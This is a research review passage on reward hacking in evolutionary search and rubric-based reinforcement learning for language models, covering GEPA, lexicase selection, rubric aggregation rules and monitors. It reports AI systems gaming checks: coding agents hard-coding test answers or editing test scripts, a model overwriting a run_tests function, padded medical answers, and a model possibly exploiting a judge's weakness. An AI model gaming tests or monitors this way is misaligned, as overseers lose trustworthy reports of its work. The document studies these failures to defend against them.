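Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with an eight-billion-parameter model. GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO reached 48.9. GEPA needed about 3,900 runs of the system on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. Because GEPA learned from written feedback and GRPO only from a number, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

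Another experiment, on four of the tasks, changed only how GEPA chose parents. Always revising the prompt with the best average gave an overall score of 54.9, keeping the four best prompts gave 54.0, and the case-wise rule gave 61.3. Both alternatives concentrate on a few leading prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how a less greedy rule based on averages would compare.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA with a harmful objective, though they did not measure reward hacking. They reversed the score so that evolution favoured prompts that made a model fail at mathematics, but still required each prompt to state the task correctly. The resulting prompt added irrelevant facts about honey, rivers and dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. This formatting failure affected nearly every problem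 and accounted for much of the drop in accuracy. Choosing parents by their scores on separate problems did not prevent it.

### Do the evolved prompts hold up?

Several 2026 studies tested GEPA further. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) applied it to two newer models. It raised accuracy on 250 mathematics problems from 82.8% to 90.4% for one model and from 85.2% to 90.8% for the other. They attribute the second model's gain mainly to answers formatted so that the scoring program could read them, not to better mathematics. This is a harmless example of a score rising faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

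GEPA did not help either model on HotpotQA, another set of questions that require combining several facts. For one model, evolution found nothing better than the original prompt. For the other, the new prompt gained 1.3 points on the validation set and lost 0.8 on unseen questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Giummarra and colleagues explain why a validation gain of this size means little. If a method tries $k$ prompts that are no better than the original and keeps the one with the best average on $n$ examples, the apparent gain is roughly

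$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences in score between the two prompts across examples. With nine prompts, 100 examples and a $\sigma$ of 0.181, chance alone would produce a gain of about 3.8 points. The formula treats the prompts as independent, so it is only a rough guide. In mathematics, the chance gain for the second model was about 3.4 points and the actual validation gain was 6, which did carry over to unseen problems.

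Methods that use only averages can also overfit to the examples used for selection. SkillOpt edits a file of instructions and keeps an edit only if the average score improves. It raised one model's score on the selection examples from 62.0 to 77.6, but the model's score on unseen questions fell by 3.2 points.

An average can also rise while a system loses abilities. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved agents with four methods, including GEPA, in four combinations of software and tasks. They ran each agent eight times on every task. Each of the sixteen evolved agents solved some tasks that the original agent never solved, but failed every time on others that the original sometimes solved. The average success rate of GEPA's agents changed by between −1.8 and +2.7 points. Choosing parents case by case kept different strengths in the population, but the developer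 received only one agent, which lacked some of those strengths.

GEPA's test on a small batch is another weak point. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) found in *AdaGEPA* that a revision can beat its parent on the batch without beating it on the full validation set. They first tried filling the whole batch with examples that exposed the parent's weaknesses, which produced better prompts early on but did not reliably improve the final result. Replacing at most one example worked better and raised the average validation score on six tasks. As with informed down-sampling, a batch of unusual cases can misrepresent the whole task.

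*KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, includes a recipe for having an AI agent build the GEPA optimizer. The recipe includes an instruction, in capital letters, not to hack the reward or cheat to fit the data, but no test of whether the agent complies.

### Lexicase selection in a protein model

The most direct use of lexicase selection within reinforcement learning is in work on proteins. *MGPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write a protein's three-dimensional structure as a sequence of tokens. For each protein, the model proposes eight structures. An evolutionary search then mutates them over seven rounds to produce 56 more, and the model trains on the original eight and 24 of the mutants.

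Zhang and colleagues built nine interchangeable versions of this search. One of them, ELEX, uses ε-lexicase selection to decide which structures survive a round. Its cases are the components of the reward, such as two measures of similarity to the protein's known structure, along with a measure of how much a candidate differs from earlier ones. ELEX recomputes the tolerance for each remaining pool but keeps it at or above a fixed minimum. After each selection, it removes the winner and repeats until it has enough survivors.

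Lexicase selection can keep several distinct survivors by removing each winner from the pool before choosing the next. This gives compromises a chance that choosing a single parent does not. For example, if strict lexicase selection must keep two of the reports H, K and S, H survives 62.5% of the time, because it has a good chance of being chosen once K or S has been removed.

Even when ELEX has chosen the survivors, the training step that follows adds the reward components together, so a high score on one can again offset a low score on another. To compute advantages, the method groups the mutants by structure and compares each with its group's average. This lets a promising family of structures improve even while its scores are below the overall average, but an improving family of exploits could benefit in the same way.

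The main results used a different version of the search, so they do not show what ELEX contributes to a trained model. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure reward hacking. Their rewards compare each structure with a known correct one, which is harder to exploit than a judge's opinion.

### When the final selector can be fooled

VPO produces varied answers and leaves the final choice to a search procedure. Whether the variety helps depends on what that procedure can detect. Suppose one model, trained on mean scores, writes only K, and another, trained with VPO, writes H, K and S. If the procedure selects by the same mean, it picks K from both models, so the variety makes no difference. If it uses only the faulty accuracy test, it picks K from the first model and S from the second, and S is arguably worse. If it can check the figures, it picks H from the second model, but the first model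 provides no honest report to pick.

A larger pool is also more likely to contain rare exploits. If 1% of answers contain a trick that always fools the selector, the chance that at least one answer contains it is 26% with 30 answers and 95% with 300. This risk is greatest when the search is large, which is also when VPO is most useful.

VPO's training does little to reduce the risk, because adding an answer to a set can never lower the set's reward. Training removes S only if another answer in its place would add more to the set's reward. Training on the mean gives S a strongly negative signal, so it would remove this exploit but reinforce K.

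The OpenEvolve experiment had such a selector. The fraction of tests a program passed guided the search, and a program that passed all of them counted as a solution. A program that merely recognized the test inputs could therefore have counted as one, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do not report checking for such programs. Hidden tests at the final step would make a varied pool more useful, because the selector could replace a program that failed them with one that solved the problem and that a narrower model might never have written.

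## Experiments that measure reward hacking under rubrics

Unlike the experiments with VPO and GEPA, several 2026 studies of rubrics measure reward hacking. In these studies, researchers check a trained model's answers against criteria or judges not used in its training. Rubrics suit this kind of test because the judge model gives a verdict on each criterion, so researchers can change how the verdicts are combined without changing the criteria.

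### From verdicts to one reward

The usual reward is a weighted sum. Let $s_i(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight, which is negative for things a response should avoid. Then

$$R(y) = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right),$$

where the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a parent asks for advice about a two-month-old baby with a fever. The rubric gives 3 points for telling the parent to seek urgent care and 1 point for each of nine easier criteria. Four of the nine also concern urgency, such as listing warning signs, and the other five concern home care and follow-up. A direct answer recommends urgent care and meets only those four easier criteria about urgency, so it scores 7 of 12 points. A padded answer meets all nine easier criteria but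 never recommends urgent care, and it scores 9. The direct answer would score higher only if recommending urgent care were worth more than 5 points.

| Rule | Direct answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Groups that must hold in full | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Weighted sum, but zero without urgent care | 0.58 | 0 |
| Whole rubric must hold | 0 | 0 |
| Strict lexicase, chance of selection | 0.17 | 0.83 |

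The second rule divides the criteria into groups $I_1,\dots,I_K$, here urgency, home care and follow-up. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria only if the response complies with all of them. With $q_i = 1$ for compliance and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|.$$

Grouping changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose the model recommends urgent care 10% of the time and meets each of the four related criteria 90% of the time, independently. Under the weighted sum, recommending urgent care one percentage point more often raises the average reward three times as much as meeting a related criterion one percentage point more often. Under grouping, it raises the average reward nine times as much, because the related criteria earn nothing unless the answer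 also recommends urgent care. But gains in one group can still make up for failure in another. If the rubric had three more home-care criteria, the padded answer would earn 8 of 15 points and beat the direct answer again.

Strict lexicase selection favours the padded answer even more than the weighted sum does. The two answers differ on six criteria, and the direct answer is better on only one of them, so it wins only when that one comes up before the other five. Lexicase orders the criteria at random, so the extra weight on urgent care has no effect.

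### The same criteria, combined differently

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, to answer medical questions. The rubrics came from a public collection and typically had 20 to 30 criteria. Training used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses to each prompt. A small model from ByteDance's Doubao family judged whether responses met the criteria.

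The researchers then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. Its agreement score with individual physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 between physicians.

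The results for the smaller model are averages over three training runs, except in the first row.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
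| One rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by 28. The only information in one prompt was that a baby had a fever. The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be hard to find in a long text.

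Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, did slightly better. It has a language model rewrite the list as two to five descriptions, each ending with a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it answered the fever question in half the length and met both criteria. These rules therefore improved the independent measure as well as the training score compared with the weighted sum, but every trained model in the table still gave far less appropriate answers than the untrained one.

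Strictness alone probably does not explain the improvement. Giving each rewritten group partial credit on a four-level scale produced an appropriateness of 36.3, about the same as all-or-nothing credit. Having the judge give the whole list a single score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric, even though a judge scoring this way can let strengths outweigh a weakness. Under all the successful rules, no criterion adds a fixed amount to the score on its own. Lexicase selection does not share this property, because it compares responses on one criterion at a time.

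In the grouped version, the judge read all the criteria in a group and returned one verdict, whereas the formula multiplies separate verdicts. Reading the criteria together may have made the judge more careful, so grouping may have affected the results through the judging as well as the arithmetic.

The strictest version, in which one rewritten group covered the whole rubric, weakened the training signal. In about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses, every response received the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such a set. Appropriateness did not drop, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

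### Other explanations for the loss

The trained answers were about four times as long as the untrained ones, which could have explained their lower appropriateness, but lowering the length limit cut them by 42% and left appropriateness almost unchanged. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, mostly by keeping the model from learning much.

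A missing criterion explains more. The researchers added one item to every rubric to check whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person. Under the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar reversal, in which judges with a rubric preferred the trained model and judges without one preferred the original. It attributes the reversal to failures that the rubric doesn't mention, which is compatible with the missing-criterion explanation. However, the added item closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so appropriateness is a less independent measure for the models trained on it.

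The judge also contributed to the reward hacking. Before training, on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training on the weighted sum, this rose to about 45%. The model had therefore learned to write answers that this kind of judge overrates, an error that no rule for combining verdicts can correct.

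Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, also compared pairs of medical answers without seeing a rubric. Among pairs with a clear preference, they chose the untrained model over the weighted-sum model 66% and 94% of the time, respectively. They chose it over the ProRubric model 33% and 80% of the time. Both judges therefore found the answers worse after weighted-sum training, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro found them better after ProRubric training.

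The effect varies by subject. On a separate set of general criteria for appropriateness, training on the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss. Those criteria require real steps in a derivation, so a model can't satisfy many of them with little effort.

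### A gate for essential criteria

A developer who knows which criteria are critical can make the reward depend on them directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide each rubric into essential and additional criteria. Each criterion has a score $\tilde s_k$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}}\; m_{\text{format}} \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k.$$

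The gate $m_{\text{content}}$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met, scoring at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The other factor, $m_{\text{format}}$, is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixing languages. In the fever example, a gate on urgent care would reduce the padded answer's reward to 0, however many other criteria it met.

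Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads images on three public question sets. The comparison method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), checked only the final answer. They tested both methods on 15 public benchmarks, most of which have known answers, so a response that satisfied the rubric without being correct would not score well.

| Training questions | RLVR | Gated rubric |
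|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The original model averaged 73.5, so the gated rubric improved real accuracy, and by 0.8 to 1.7 points more than RLVR did. Both columns are somewhat inflated because Yu and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose the best saved version of each model. On many benchmarks, the RLVR model stopped improving or got worse later in training, while the rubric-trained model usually held its gains for longer.

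These results don't show how much the gate contributed, because the method also used extra criteria, rescaled the scores within each set of responses and checked many criteria with ordinary computer code. Measuring the gate's effect would require a comparison with the same rubric and no gate. That comparison would also show whether the gate removes too much signal, since all the rewards are 0 on a prompt where every response fails an essential criterion.

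Strict rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues' reward model scored 95.0% of criteria correctly but scored every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of responses, even though the rubrics had only about three criteria each. With 30 criteria, the same accuracy, and independent errors, a perfect response would pass every criterion only about one time in five. Gating only a few essential criteria limits this problem. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, limits it in a different way. Violating a strict criterion gives a penalty score to one dimension of the rubric, and the reward is still a weighted average of the dimensions.

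### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the weighted sum but change which criteria count. At each training step, the method drops a random share $f$ of the criteria for a prompt and always keeps at least three. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

$$\tilde R(y;m) = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k(y)}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

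All responses to a prompt are scored on the same subset of the rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. Scoring on a subset is the rubric version of down-sampling in genetic programming, but it saves no computation because the judge evaluates the whole rubric in one call.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on prompts from other benchmarks and had both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the answers. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

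The table gives the stronger judge's scores. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
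| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Late scores were higher with dropout in almost every setting. The reward on the full training rubric barely changed, so dropout did not simply slow training down. Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model fell 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge during training.

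Most of these settings had only one training run. The exception is the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. One run averaged 26.2, as in the table, and the other averaged 23.1, no better than the run without dropout. The medical gains are therefore within ordinary variation between runs. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to such variation, although it also rests on single runs.

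The stronger judge's score is still a sum over separate criteria, so it can detect answers that fooled the training judge but not answers that offset a critical failure with points on other criteria. Coverage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was such a score, and it rose while appropriateness collapsed.

### Why dropout is not lexicase selection

Dropout and lexicase selection both use random subsets or orders of the criteria, but dropout still adds up the verdicts within each subset. Yang and colleagues show what this means for training. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ for response $i$ minus the average verdict for all responses to the prompt, and let $u_i(m) = \sum_k m_k w_k \delta_{k,i}$ be the response's advantage before GRPO rescales it. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

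$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(m)] = (1-f)\,u_i(\mathbf 1),$$

where $u_i(\mathbf 1)$ is the advantage under the full rubric. To get the variance, square each criterion's contribution $w_k\delta_{k,i}$, add up the squares and multiply the total by $f(1-f)$.

Dropping criteria shrinks a response's average advantage only by a constant factor, so the response that the weighted sum favours is still favoured on average. In the fever example with half the criteria dropped, the padded answer scores higher 58% of the time, the direct answer scores higher 25% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. Lexicase selection also favours the padded answer here, but for a different reason. One criterion decides each selection, and most of the deciding criteria are easy.

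Dropout adds noise, especially when an advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of tricks aimed at a single criterion, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The same noise would also slow the learning of a single critical decision. In the fever example, nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the urgent-care criterion.

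Duplicate criteria weaken dropout, as they weaken the protection of specialists in lexicase selection. If three criteria state the same requirement and each drops out independently half the time, all three are absent together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4B medical model, falls to about 0.9 points when both runs of each method are included.

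POW3R, a method that puts more weight on the criteria where responses differ most, did worse than ordinary training in medicine, averaging 27.0 compared with 28.2. Tripling weights also failed in the other medical experiment.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) change the criteria more gradually, adding a new one every 100 steps. A frozen copy of the original model compares the responses in pairs on each criterion, and a response's score is its share of wins. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the training reward for fiction rose almost to its maximum, but the stories didn't consistently improve. With the new method, people preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. Human preference is a more independent measure than another rubric score,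 but the method changed both the comparisons and the schedule, so the result doesn't separate their effects. The method also still added the criteria together, unlike lexicase selection.

### Gaming the wording of a single criterion

Keeping criteria separate helps only if meeting each one requires the behaviour it describes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused. Grouping criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, perhaps because many groups had already failed.

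Judge models sometimes give full credit to responses that lack the correct answer. Yu and colleagues describe a response to a question about which part of a power plant makes steam. It described a heat exchange vessel at length and never named the boiler, but got full credit. So did a response that surrounded a list of book prices with meaningless mathematics and never said which book was cheapest. Both responses scored 0 when a language model only extracted the stated answer and ordinary code checked it.

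Yu and colleagues also tested their reward model on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. On those written to deceive it, the model gave credit in 18.0% of the decisions where it should have refused, compared with 21.2% without the code-based checks. The two versions were about equally accurate on normal responses, so testing only on those would not have shown the difference. Deceiving the model is especially valuable under a gate, because passing one essential criterion can release the reward for all the others.

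In other cases the judge applies a criterion correctly, but the criterion itself is flawed. Yang and colleagues reproduce a medical rubric for a question about a common elbow injury in children. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two names for the injury to appear at least twice each. A response can meet both without giving better advice, and even a perfect judge would have to pass it. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) call this linguistic reward hacking, in which a response satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its purpose. They describe the concept as their own synthesis of earlier work.

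Better judges and better rubrics address different parts of this problem. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stronger judges greatly reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. Weak judges often pass a response that meets only part of a compound criterion. They may make the same mistake with a group of criteria that must all be met, since such a group is a long compound criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

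### No direct test of lexicase selection

No study published by early December 2026 appears to apply lexicase ordering to a language model's reward and measure reward hacking. The closest is ELEX, a protein search by Zhang and colleagues, who did not measure hacking. ELEX does keep withheld answers and test labels out of the cases, as a fair test would have to.

Other papers use similar terms but address different questions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a language model on objectives in a fixed order of priority. If urgent care always came first, this approach would select the direct answer every time, whereas lexicase selection, which uses a random order, selects it one time in six. Two other papers use language models to improve genetic programming. In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI*, AI agents configure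 the selection method, and in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026), language models write it.

Researchers could first test lexicase selection on saved sets of responses, without training a new model. The judges in these experiments already produce a verdict for every criterion, so researchers could calculate which response lexicase selection would choose from each set and compare its appropriateness with that of the response the weighted sum ranks highest. They could then train one model with each rule, using the same criteria and judge, and score both models on the physicians' criteria. Lexicase selection should do well when at least one response in a set meets nearly every criterion. When every response is either direct or padded, the fever example suggests that it would do worse than a weighted sum with a heavy weight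 on urgent care, and much worse than a gate.

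## Exploits observed in practice

Without a direct test, recorded exploits give some indirect evidence about lexicase selection, because we can ask whether combining the same scores differently would have rejected them. That depends on whether the exploit offsets failures on some cases with high scores on others, games a single case, or games every case at once.

### Program repair and simulated creatures

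Some of the best-known recorded exploits come from GenProg, a 2009 system that uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. It varies the program's code and favours variants that pass more tests. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, lists several "repairs" that passed the tests without fixing the program.

One target was a faulty sorting program whose tests checked only that its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always output nothing, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg's solution deleted the file and output nothing. A third target was a web server with a security hole in the feature that receives data from users. GenProg removed the feature, and the program still passed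 the five tests of normal behaviour because none of them covered it.

All three programs passed every test, so the mean, the minimum and lexicase selection would all have treated them as perfect, like the report that overwrote its tests in the earlier example. Better tests did help. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair of the web server. Weimer also suggests checking the tests themselves, by asking whether a program that is empty, never stops or always crashes could pass them.

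According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, the other programs in the population also received perfect scores once the file was deleted. Lexicase selection would then have chosen parents at random, because every program had the same score vector.

GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, but *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that only two of these had been repaired correctly. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported repairs gave the right output on the test inputs. Some test scripts had checked only whether the program exited with a success code. Of the 110 repairs that did give the right output on every test input, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program.

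Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong repairs and ran GenProg again, but it found no repairs. One possible reason is that most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so the number of passed tests gave no guidance until a repair was complete. Lexicase selection would face the same problem until some variant passed the failing test. It could then select a variant that passed by breaking several other functions, which selection by total score would reject.

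The clearest case of compensation involves simulated creatures built from blocks. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve to walk. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, moving fast enough during the fall to make up for lying still afterwards.

If each second were a separate case, a walking creature would beat a fallen one on the later seconds. But lexicase selection could use this difference only after a walker had evolved. In a population where nothing else moved, the falling creature would be best on the early seconds and tied on the rest, so it would win every selection. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

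Stopping an exploit by changing the test cases sometimes takes several attempts. Charles Ofria, who studies digital evolution, wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's fixed inputs and stop replicating during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication.

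Lehman and colleagues explain that an organism doing this half the time had an even chance of passing. Once the inputs varied, requiring five independent passes could have helped by cutting that chance to about 3%. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during the run itself.

### Hard-coded answers and partial solutions

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how often coding agents cheat when cheating is easy. Each agent worked on 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained the tests and the script that ran them. It could read and edit both. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

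Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded test answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times and Google's Gemini CLI never did. Gemini CLI edited the test script once, although its program was correct. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. All three agents ran on models from 2025. In a separate comparison that included newer models, Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend over time.

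Claude Code also produced 30 programs that the researchers call heuristic solutions. Such a program might solve small inputs correctly but return the same answer for all large ones. The researchers consider this undesirable but not blatant reward hacking. The table shows how Claude Code's programs did on the 145 unambiguous problems.

| Type of program | Failed a visible test | Failed only held-out tests | Passed all tests |
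|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 49 | 2 | 61 |
| Heuristic solution | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard-coded answers | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The scoring rule matters for the 26 heuristic or hard-coded programs that failed a visible test. Under a pass-rate reward, the tests they passed could offset the ones they failed, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give them zero. Lexicase selection would reliably reject them only once the group contained a correct program, as with the brute-force program described earlier.

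However, these rules can't tell dishonest partial solutions from honest ones. An all-or-nothing reward would also give zero to the 49 honest attempts that failed a visible test. Of the seven other heuristic or hard-coded programs, four failed the held-out tests and three passed every test.

According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the DeepCoder team rewarded a program only if it passed every sampled test within a time limit. The team chose this all-or-nothing rule to discourage tricks such as printing memorized answers to public tests. The rule works against a program that has memorized the answers to some of the sampled tests, but not against one that has memorized them all.

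Gabor and colleagues also compared ways of detecting exploits. Across all the agents and problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Ten were hard-coded or heuristic, and the other four were legitimate programs that were too slow or mishandled an unusual input. Judge models given the problem and the program did better. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 caught every confirmed exploit but wrongly flagged one legitimate program, and GPT-4.1 made no errors.

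Held-out tests therefore added little to the judge's verdict. Unlike any scoring rule, the judge could detect hard-coded answers in the code itself. But there were only a dozen confirmed examples, and people mainly reviewed programs that an automatic method had flagged, so the count would leave out exploits that every method missed.

### Overwriting the tests

EvilGenie measures what trained models do, while an experiment with the small model Qwen3-4B recorded how an exploit spreads during training. The model had to solve programming problems, and a function called `run_tests` checked each solution. The prompt named this function but didn't mention that the model could replace it by defining its own function with the same name.

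Before training, the model used or attempted this exploit in 0.09% of its responses. It learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO in every run. After 200 steps, 79% of its responses to new problems passed only because the model had replaced the function. Another 14% solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. Some replacements returned without checking anything, and others contained wrong tests written to match the model's answer.

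As in the earlier example of overwritten tests, combining the results differently would not have helped. If one response in a group of 16 overwrites the tests and the other 15 fail, GRPO gives the overwriting response an advantage of about +3.9, ignoring a small reward for correct formatting.

The researchers added a monitor during training to detect the exploit, and either penalized flagged responses or left them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced the exploit to about 0% and leaving responses out reduced it to 0.9%. Both resulting models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

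Imperfect monitors could work too. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was only about 80% accurate during training, but its penalties prevented the exploit in all three runs. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time. Its penalties still gave some protection because it caught most of the exploits, but it also penalized many honest responses, and the model being trained became worse at programming. When the researchers used the judge to exclude responses from training instead of penalizing them, the exploit spread in two of three runs.

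Inoculation prompting asks for the exploit during training so that the model is less likely to use it when nobody asks. It gave only partial protection, and the results varied widely between runs.

A monitor can also be exploited. In one run where the exploit spread despite the judge, the model's responses grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. This suggests that the model may have exploited the judge's weakness, but there were too few runs to be confident.

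### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

Flawed tests do not always make an exploit spread. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 simple tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about a hundred per task). Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set of tests. After an audit, Zhang classified about 48% of them as actually wrong and attributed the other failures to problems with the tests. Every one had passed all the original tests, so another scoring rule would have rewarded them too.

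The share of such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The larger test set scored programs more accurately, but models trained with it did only 0.2 percentage points better on unseen tasks. A gap above 0.75 points was unlikely, according to the analysis.

The contrast with the overwritten tests may arise because replacing the test function works on every task, so training reinforces the same behaviour across all the prompts. A wrong program usually passes the tests for just one task. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training, and longer training could give different results.

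### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

In SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles, a model reads descriptions of trains, some heading east and others west, and must write a rule that separates them. A correct rule might be that a train heads east if it has a red car. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some models instead list the eastbound trains by name. The ordinary checker accepts this memorized list because it labels every given train correctly.

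If each train were a case, the list and the real rule would have identical score vectors. Helff and colleagues tell them apart by renaming every train and car while leaving properties such as colour unchanged. The real rule still works, but the list fails because it contains only the old names. This check needs no new labelled examples, but it would not catch a list that identified each train by a full description of its cars, because renaming leaves those descriptions unchanged.

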